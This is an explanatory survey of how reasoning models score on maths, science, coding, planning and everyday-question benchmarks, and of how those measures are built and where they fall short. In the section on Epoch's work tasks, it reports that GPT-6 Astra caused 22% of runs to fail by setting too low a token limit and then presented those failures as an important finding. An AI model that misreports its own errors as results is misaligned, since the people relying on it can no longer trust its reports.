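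Researchers often measure performance across many problems with FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, commissioned the problems from mathematicians, and a program can check each answer. Tiers 1 to 3 run from advanced undergraduate work to early research, and Tier 4 is harder. Tech Jack Solutions, relying on reports of Epoch AI's results, says Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Because these scores are so close, the test can no longer show much about which problems are hard for such a model.

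### Scientific questions and scientific research

Multiple-choice science tests have also lost most of their usefulness for assessing the most advanced models. GPQA asks graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In 2023 tests, specialists in the relevant field answered about 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with access to the web. Developers usually report scores on a harder subset of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on this subset, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported a score of about 92% for GPT-5.2.

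Newer tests require a model to do scientific work. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a model carries out scientific computing tasks through a command line. According to AI/TLDR's *Daily Digest* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7% on this test, and its successor, released about three months later, scored 52.6%.

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced the most striking research result, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes break down. According to Scientific American, in rare cases the equations give an infinite speed at some points, which is impossible in a real fluid. This proof also has a Lean certificate. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge, who were also working with several language models, had been using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denies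 this. The dispute is partly about credit, but it also affects what the proof shows about the model's ability, since knowing which method is promising can greatly shorten the search for a proof.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Such problems suit reasoning models because the whole argument can be written down, whereas a claim about a new drug or material must be tested by experiment.

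### Coding and the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures strength in coding by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve for the model's probability of success. If a task takes a person time $t$, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

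Here $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 27 hours, or that it is reliable on shorter tasks. If $\beta$ is 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person about five and a half hours, and would reach 95% only on tasks that take less than an hour.

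In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On coding and optimization, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of that year. The 27-hour figure comes from different tasks, so these three figures alone can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

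The method becomes harder to apply as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so a much longer horizon had to be extrapolated. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. The method is also biased toward software tasks with checkable answers, which METR can measure most precisely. Developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, so progress on them may be faster than progress elsewhere.

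Reasoning models' strengths differ even across technical fields. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, with separate versions for mathematics and software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

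### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small computer games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. At launch, people could solve all of the games, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

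The setup is the software that connects a model to the game, and it can control how the model receives the screen, how much of the earlier play it can read back, and which tools it has. A standard setup makes models comparable, so the fair comparison is between 70.3% and 79%. The score of 100% shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with support that suits it. The same model earned both of its scores, so the 30-point difference comes from the setup. The rise from under 1% to over 70% reflects better models, although developers could also train on similar games once the test was public.

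### Work at a research organisation

The same models do worse on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, up from 169.

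Epoch had run a similar test in October with the models then available. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe eleven tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

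Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI models' work against the requirements they would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

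The models did best at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined, and worst where they had to use judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer given the same task made a simple one. Both models had the technical skill to do the job, but GPT-6 Astra did not check whether its surprising result had an ordinary explanation, and Fable 5.1 did not account for what a reader would need.

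This is a demanding standard, because employees can usually ask questions and revise a draft. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks models can do, models will keep failing it even as they take over more of the work.

Other tests of paid work give very different figures. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from many occupations, although AI's economic effects remained muted. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an AI's work on a freelance project as at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Fable 5, up from 2.5%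 for the best system when the index began. Part of this increase comes from better supporting software for the newer models.

### Separating traces from everything else

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of progress. On three of them, reasoning models showed a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The contribution of reasoning traces is hard to isolate because developers began to use more computation for answering and more reinforcement learning in the same few months. The three measures also mostly cover mathematics and programming.

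The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. But there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone unnoticed.

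A cleaner comparison uses the same model with its thinking mode on and off. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *The Illusion of Thinking*, and also compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. They gave both models in each pair the same total number of tokens, so the one without a long trace could make more attempts. On MATH-500, a selection of the MATH problems, the two models in each pair had similar pass@k. The reasoning models scored higher on the 2024 AIME, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME.

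People did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 problems were slightly easier. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that traces help more on harder problems. The models may have done worse on the 2025 contest because fewer of its problems had appeared in their training text. To avoid this ambiguity, Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles whose difficulty they could set.

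### Planning and *The Illusion of Thinking*

The Apple researchers used four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line must change places by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
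- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

For each size of puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. On the easiest puzzles, the models without long traces did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, accuracy fell to zero for both. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although most were well below the token limit. This shortening was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini.

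Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces followed a similar pattern. On easy puzzles, the model often found the solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tended to find the right solution late, after many wrong ones, and on the hardest puzzles it never found it. Giving the model the algorithm did not help either, even though it then only had to carry out the steps. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

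Much of the dispute turned on how quickly the Tower of Hanoi grows. To move $n$ disks, one must move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then move the $n-1$ back on top of it. The minimum number of moves $M$ therefore satisfies

$$M(n)=2M(n-1)+1,\qquad M(1)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M(n)=2^n-1$$

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely drafted by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) estimated that each move takes about ten tokens to write. At that rate, the lists compare with the limit as follows.

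| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could write out the solution for 15 disks within the limit, regardless of its reasoning ability. Lawsen found a second flaw, in the River Crossing puzzles. Those with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, but the models had received zero for not solving them. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate.

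In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Their main result held, because the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where, as Lawsen had acknowledged, the list of moves takes up only a small part of the output limit. Lawsen's explanation was that models cut long answers short by choice, and in one replication a model's output did state that it would stop to save space. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the models made wrong moves early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and usually within the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. The models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

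The chance of an error on a given move seems to grow with the size of the puzzle, so the failures are not just small slips adding up over a longer list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If it succeeded in 95% of attempts and its chance of a slip were the same on every move, it should have solved about $0.95^{255/31}\approx 66\%$ of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, but its accuracy there was close to zero. It also made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Random choice of tokens was not the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed without this randomness, and did so sooner on two puzzles.

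Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself, so they excluded tools. The program for 15 disks does not show this ability, and because the recursive solution is a textbook exercise, a model may have remembered it from its training text. The program is still the better answer for someone who needs the puzzle solved. The experiments show that the models of early 2025 could know a method and still fail to follow it without tools. They do not show a fundamental barrier, and the researchers did not test people, who would also find it hard to write 255 moves without a mistake.

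Familiar wording also affects how well reasoning models plan. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested an early version of o1 on block-stacking problems from PlanBench. The model solved about 98% of them in their ordinary wording, but only about 53% when the researchers replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones without changing the logic.

Current models can plan over much longer stretches, at least when they are shown the result of each move. Mantell and Stewart tested models on Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy game. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest level, the best model won 20% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Because the original game is nearly a decade old, the researchers also used its 2026 sequel, about which the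 models had less information. At the sequel's hardest level, which is easier than the original's, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games, compared with about 95% for top players. Unlike the Apple puzzles, the game displays the current position after every action, so a model does not have to keep track of it through its own text and can see the result of a bad move before making the next one.

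## How do reasoning models do on everyday questions?

On written everyday questions, the best reasoning models now score about as well as people. Most of their remaining mistakes involve pictures, and they sometimes get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Researchers have replaced the tests several times as models caught up, and the newer tests rely heavily on questions that models are known to get wrong.

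### The older tests

The sentence about the city council and the demonstrators became the pattern for the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. Like that sentence, each question comes in two versions, with a word or two changed to reverse what a pronoun refers to. Three larger tests followed. In CommonsenseQA, the solver picks one of five answers to a short question about everyday concepts. In HellaSwag, the solver picks the likeliest of four continuations of a described activity. PIQA covers practical physics, such as how to separate an egg yolk from the white with an empty plastic bottle. (One squeezes the bottle, holds its mouth against the yolk and lets go, so that the bottle sucks the yolk in.)

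| Test | People | Early model score |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | about 92% | 58%, in a 2016 contest with similar questions |
| CommonsenseQA | 89% | 56% |
| HellaSwag | 96% | 47% |
| PIQA | 95% | 77% |

Models had largely closed these gaps before reasoning models existed. They reached about 90% on the original Winograd schemas in 2019, and in 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3% on HellaSwag for GPT-4, which wasn't trained to produce a reasoning trace. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Marcus, accepted that programs had beaten the Winograd test, but not that they had acquired common sense.

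HellaSwag results also call for caution because of how researchers built the test. They used a program to write the wrong endings and kept the ones that models of the time mistook for correct. A test built this way mainly measures the weaknesses of those models, which later models may not share.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench was an attempt to find written questions that people could still answer better than models. Its creator, Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, wrote in *Simple Bench* in 2024 that English speakers could score over 90% while leading models got less than half right. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. The questions cover space, time and social situations, and many contain a trick.

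In one of the few public questions, Beth puts four whole ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five cubes a minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. How many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? The numbers suggest a calculation. An average of five over four minutes makes 20 cubes, so if $x$ is the number she added in the third minute,

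$$4+5+x+0=20,\qquad x=11$$

The options include 11 and 20, but the right answer is 0, because a pan hot enough to fry an egg melts ice. The question is about whole cubes, and none would be whole after a minute in the hot pan, even if adding eleven at once cooled it. Some ice might remain, since melting eleven 20-gram cubes takes about 73 kilojoules, which is much of what an ordinary hob can deliver in a minute.

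Options like 11 and 20 can pull a model's score below what guessing would achieve. Random guessing would get about 17%, but GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, got 10.7%. The best scores have since risen quickly:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
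| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Average of nine people | | 83.7% |

The highest score comes from a copy of the leaderboard dated 8 September, described in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). GPT-6 Astra Pro was just behind at 86.5%, and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra, at 83.6%, almost exactly matched the human score. The introduction on the project's website, SimpleBench, says that people outperform every model tested, but it dates from when Claude Fable led with 81.9%, and the September scores contradict it.

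The human baseline, the average score of nine people who answered questions from the same test, is too imprecise to show whether people or models are ahead. Each person answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 225 answers, or about one per question. Even if all nine were equally good, chance would give their average a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, well above Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points. One answer per question is also too few to show which questions people find hard.

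An older version of the SimpleBench leaderboard, from November 2025, gives some idea of how much reasoning training helps. DeepSeek-V3 scored 18.9%, and R1, which has the same base model, scored 30.9%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved only from 44.9% to 46.4% with its thinking mode on. GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, scored 34.5%, while the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 22.8%, although o3-mini was much better at contest mathematics. The models without reasoning training were told to think step by step, so nearly all the models wrote some reasoning. These comparisons suggest that reasoning training helps with everyday questions, but that the broad knowledge of a large model helps at least as much.

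The same instructions describe the model as an expert who always picks "the most realistic answer". This hint helps with the ice cube question because it directs the model's attention to the pan rather than the arithmetic. Someone who asks a chatbot about an errand gives no such hint. SimpleBench therefore measures whether a model can apply common sense when told to be realistic, which is easier than applying it unprompted.

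### Humanity's First Exam

The newest large test of easy questions is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The test is meant to measure what the paper calls the reliability floor, which is whether a model gets an elementary question right every time, even when the details change.

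The researchers assembled 500 trial prompts from widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes, public lists of failures, and questions from elementary exams. They sorted the abilities involved into 23 kinds, such as counting objects and identifying colours. They then wrote new questions, called seed prompts, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Each seed had to depend on a single ability, and reviewers had to agree that it was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

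Finally, the researchers gave each candidate question four times to each of five models available in May and June 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts was wrong. This filter can keep questions that models usually get right. If every model answered a question correctly 95% of the time, the question would still be kept with probability $1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$. But the filter removes questions that models never miss, which must make up a large part of everyday use, so a model that gets 3% of this exam wrong should get a far smaller share of ordinary easy questions wrong. The same caution applies to other sets of questions known for causing models to make mistakes, such as BrainBench (a collection of brainteasers) and the Car Wash Test.

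The finished exam has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variations that keep its logic but change the wording, objects or layout. One public prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue, and the model has to get all five right.

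In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) counts 79 families of prompts with pictures and 57 with text only. Many of the text questions have little to do with common sense. Thirteen families test whether a model can follow restrictive instructions, some purely about format, and eight test whether it can manipulate symbols by a rule. Only four families, or 16 prompts, come under "Commonsense and Physical Reasoning", which covers basic physics, gravity and the fact that objects continue to exist when out of sight, so a model could fail all four and still pass 97% of the exam. Another two families cover cause and effect.

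### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including the leading ones and faster, cheaper ones. The top five got between 96% and 98% of the prompts right on single attempts. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives the three highest scores as 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 96.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The models had no web search and could not run code.

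The exam's main score is based on pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a problem are right. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced this measure in 2024 for AI agents that deal with customers. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass}^k=p^k$$

For $p=0.96$ and $k=4$, pass^4, which requires all four answers to be right, is $0.96^4\approx 85\%$, while pass@4, which requires only one right answer, is above 99.999%. Pass@k suits a mathematician who needs only one good proof and can discard the failed ones, but pass^k is better for someone who relies on every answer without checking it.

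Researchers estimate pass^k by making $n$ attempts at a prompt, counting the number $c$ that are right, and calculating

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no error. DeepMind sampled each prompt six times. With $n=6$ and $k=4$, the estimate is 1 if all six attempts are right, but even one error lowers it to 5/15, or a third, and two errors lower it to 1/15.

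Family pass^4 is stricter still. A model has to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 right answers in a row. If its chances on the four prompts are $p_1,\dots,p_4$, the probability of this is

$$\text{family pass}^4=p_1^4\,p_2^4\,p_3^4\,p_4^4$$

A model's score is its average over all 136 families. The top five models scored between 80.5% (Google's Gemini 4 Carbon) and 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra), with an average of 85.8%. The lowest-scoring of the 18 models got 18.6%.

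A model with the same 97.8% chance of getting each answer right would pass only $0.978^{16}\approx 70\%$ of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. If they all fell in the 7.6% of families that it failed, it got about 29% of the answers in those families wrong. It seems to be dependable on most of the exam and unreliable on about ten families. This is better for users than the same number of errors spread evenly, provided they can tell which kinds of question are affected.

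Kelly and colleagues compare family pass^4 with family pass@4, a lenient score that requires only one success. The top five models all scored 100% on family pass@4. The researchers call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap, and they interpret it as the gap between what a model can do and what it does consistently. It ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for the worst model.

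That interpretation gives the lenient score too much weight, because many of these questions have few plausible answers. A model that cannot count the mugs but guesses a number from three to six will be right a quarter of the time, and at least one of four such guesses will be right with probability $1-0.75^4\approx 0.68$. All twelve models in the paper's main comparison scored at least 98.5% on the lenient measure, which suggests the measure is very easy to pass. Some of the gap is surely due to inconsistency, but some may come from questions the models cannot answer and sometimes guess correctly.

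The exam is also too small to separate models with similar scores. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers recalculated the scores 10,000 times, each time drawing 136 families at random from the exam, with repeats allowed. They kept each family together because a model that misses one prompt is likely to miss the others in its family. By a simpler calculation, a score of 92.4% on 136 families has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way.

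### Pictures are the weak point

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounts for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. Visual errors are so common partly because 58% of the exam's prompts include a picture. Even so, prompts with pictures produced, on average, at least about twice as many errors per prompt as those with text only.

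Kelly and colleagues report that additional test-time compute improved results far less on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks, probably because a reasoning trace consists of words. A model that has to follow a rule step by step can write down each step and check it, but a model that has misjudged where an object is may only keep reasoning from the wrong location.

A person who is unsure about a picture looks more closely, and tools let models do the same. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) describes a test in which models could use code and image tools to inspect scientific pictures, which were much harder than pictures of coffee mugs. The best score was 64%, and models often got questions wrong even after inspecting the pictures at length. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% against 59%. Many models solved a similar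 number of tasks at least once in three attempts, but the top scorers solved far more of them all three times. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 103 of the 161 tasks every time.

The picture results are weak evidence about common sense as Davis and Marcus use the term. Someone who miscounts mugs still knows what a mug is and why it steams. The exam's visual errors look more like failures of perception than ignorance of the world, but they may be just as harmful in practice. A household robot may know that a glass will break if it falls, yet still drop one because it misjudges where the table ends.

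### What is a fair human score?

DeepMind also gave the questions to people. Faisal reports that each seed prompt in the final set was answered correctly by at least three of four human raters, and that raters were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher, at 97.8%, even though DeepMind had selected the questions to be easy for people and hard for earlier models. If the 90.8% covers the same seeds, about 37% of them had one rater who answered incorrectly, so "easy" here means that most people get a question right.

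DeepMind's raters do not provide a human score to compare with 85.8%, because each person would have to answer each question several times as if for the first time. A model starts afresh on every attempt, whereas a person remembers the question and probably the answer. The measure is also severe. People who were right 90.8% of the time, the raters' average, would pass only $0.908^{16}\approx 21\%$ of the families if their errors were spread evenly, barely more than the weakest model. Real people would presumably do better, because their errors would also be concentrated in the harder families, but it is unclear by how much.

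Their errors may also have different causes. A rater paid to answer hundreds of questions may stop paying attention and make mistakes they would correct at once if someone pointed them out. Such slips should count if the purpose of the comparison is to judge whether a model could replace a person on a dull task, since the person would make them at work too, but not if the purpose is to learn what people understand.

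The same answers can also produce very different human scores, depending on how they are combined. Suppose four people take a four-question test and each misses a different question. Their average is 75%. As a group, they score 100% if a question counts as correct when a majority, or even one person, gets it right, but 0% if everyone must get it right. Comparing a model's average with the group's 100% would make people look much better than the model, even if the model did as well as each of them.

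The human scores listed for the ARC-AGI puzzles were calculated in different ways. The 98% for the first version was the score of one person who attempted all 100 tasks, while the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each task. The online post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that, according to the test's own technical paper, the ARC-AGI-2 figure should be about 53%. The best models had scored above 53% but were still some way below 100%, so whether they had overtaken people depends on which figure is used.

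The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 originally compared models with the second-best human player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before a player had any way of knowing. The second-best result among many players therefore depended partly on luck, and the organisers revised the scoring.

For everyday questions, the fairest standard is probably the average score of a large and varied sample of people, reported with the spread between them. SimpleBench, with nine people, and Humanity's First Exam, with four raters per question, both fall far short of that. Philip's original estimate that people could score over 90% on SimpleBench also shows why human performance needs to be measured. Someone who writes a trick question already knows the trick, so they can easily overestimate how many others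 will see it.

### People disagree about common sense

All these tests assume that each question has an answer nearly everyone would accept. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts examined that assumption in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They showed each of 2,046 people some of 4,407 statements and asked whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

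A person's score is $\sqrt{c\,a}$, the geometric mean of how often the person agreed with the majority ($c$) and how often they correctly predicted what the majority thought ($a$). Someone who agreed with the majority 80% of the time and predicted its view correctly 70% of the time would score $\sqrt{0.8\times0.7}\approx 0.75$. Including the prediction is reasonable because common sense is partly knowing what to expect others to know.

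Agreement was strongest on plainly worded factual statements about the physical world and much weaker elsewhere. Whiting and Watts found few statements that any large group of people all accepted. This is a reason to trust the ice cube question more than one about, say, how to respond politely to an awkward gift. A test of social common sense may partly measure whether the model shares the social background of whoever wrote the answers.

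Researchers later treated language models as extra respondents, and most of the models scored below the median person. They also had models simulate a whole population, but how much the simulated people agreed on each statement correlated only modestly with how much real people agreed. Smaller models with published weights often matched or beat the largest commercial ones. These models predate the current generation, so their ranking is out of date.

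A model can also score low on this measure because it is right about something most people get wrong. If most respondents believed that people use only a tenth of their brains, a model that rejected the claim would lose credit for disagreeing with them, though it could still earn credit for predicting that they would believe it. The measure rewards typical answers, which are useful in a system that has to anticipate what people will assume.

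### How large is the gap now?

The best models now match or exceed people's average accuracy on both SimpleBench and Humanity's First Exam. The remaining gap is mainly in reliability, particularly with pictures, and it varies greatly between models. Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in the same month, passed 73.7% of the families in Humanity's First Exam, nearly 19 points below GPT-6.2 Astra. A model's general strength is therefore a poor guide to how consistently it answers easy questions.

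The gap is widest for the small, fast models that developers often choose because they are cheap. A model that answered 90% of questions correctly, with its errors spread evenly, would pass about 19% of the families, close to the lowest score on the exam. Someone who asked it a single easy question would usually get a good answer and might reasonably trust it with the next one. Over 16 such questions, the chance of at least one wrong answer would be more than 80%.

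## Why can a model solve hard problems and miss easy ones?

The best-known easy question that strong models miss is the Car Wash Test, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance suggests walking. On 19 February 2026, four days after the question was first posted, Wunderlich published results for 53 models on the website of Opper, a company that gives developers access to many AI models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 chose "drive". When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times, five models were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. Across all 530 runs, 106 answers (20%) were right.

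Most wrong answers said that walking such a short distance is quicker and saves fuel. Some right answers were no more sensible. In the single run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving. It made the same argument in the next ten runs but recommended walking each time.

Opper also had the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly said "drive". Only seven of the models did better. Some people may have tapped a button without reading carefully, so the figure could understate how well attentive people would do. The scores for individual models are much less precise. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

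Newer models had not solved the problem by mid-2026. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, as they stood in July, whether to walk or drive across the street to get new tyres fitted to one's car. On average, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time. None of the ten was a Claude Fable or GPT-6 model.

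### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests for such failures more broadly than a single question can, using 100 questions in 20 categories, with each category built around a different kind of mistake. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore where a boat is due for repair. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 in thinking mode scored highest, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored lowest, at 39.7%. Thinking mode added only 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3 for GPT-5.4. It raised both models' scores on questions about social intent by more than 25 points, but lowered GPT-5.4's score on naive physics by 26.7 points.

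These category results rest on very few answers. Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, which would make 1,000 responses, but also gives the total as 300. The scores fit 300. Each category has five questions, so asking each one ten times would give 50 responses per category. Every score would then be a multiple of 2%, and a change of 26.7 points would be impossible. Asking each question three times would give 15 responses, and four of those 15 make 26.7 points. The overall gain from thinking is then nine or ten more correct answers out of 300.

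BrainBench assumes that people find its questions trivial, but Tang did not measure how people do on them. The Car Wash Test shows that this assumption needs checking. Three of the questions never got a correct answer from any model, and without human answers it is impossible to tell whether they reveal a shared blind spot or are flawed. BrainBench is decent evidence that failures like the car wash one come in many forms and that thinking mode did not remove them, but it is weak evidence about which forms thinking reduces or worsens.

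### Familiar wording and the usual answer

The simplest explanation is that familiar wording triggers the answer that is usually right. Most advice about short trips favours walking, and the car wash is an exception. If this is correct, models' answers should change with the distance, even though the distance is irrelevant. They did change when Opper's *I want to wash my car* put the car wash 8,500 metres away, with 44 of 46 votes for driving. The answers from Amazon's two Nova models, for example, cited the long walk but did not mention that the car had to be there.

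Li and colleagues measured the effect precisely in seven models with published weights. For each distance $d$, they calculated how strongly a model favoured walking:

$$s(d)=\log P(\text{walk})-\log P(\text{drive})$$

They did this at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. In a model that treated the car's presence as essential, $s$ would be below zero for the car wash at every distance. Instead, in all seven models the two curves had much the same shape, and the car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount:

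$$s_{\text{wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta$$

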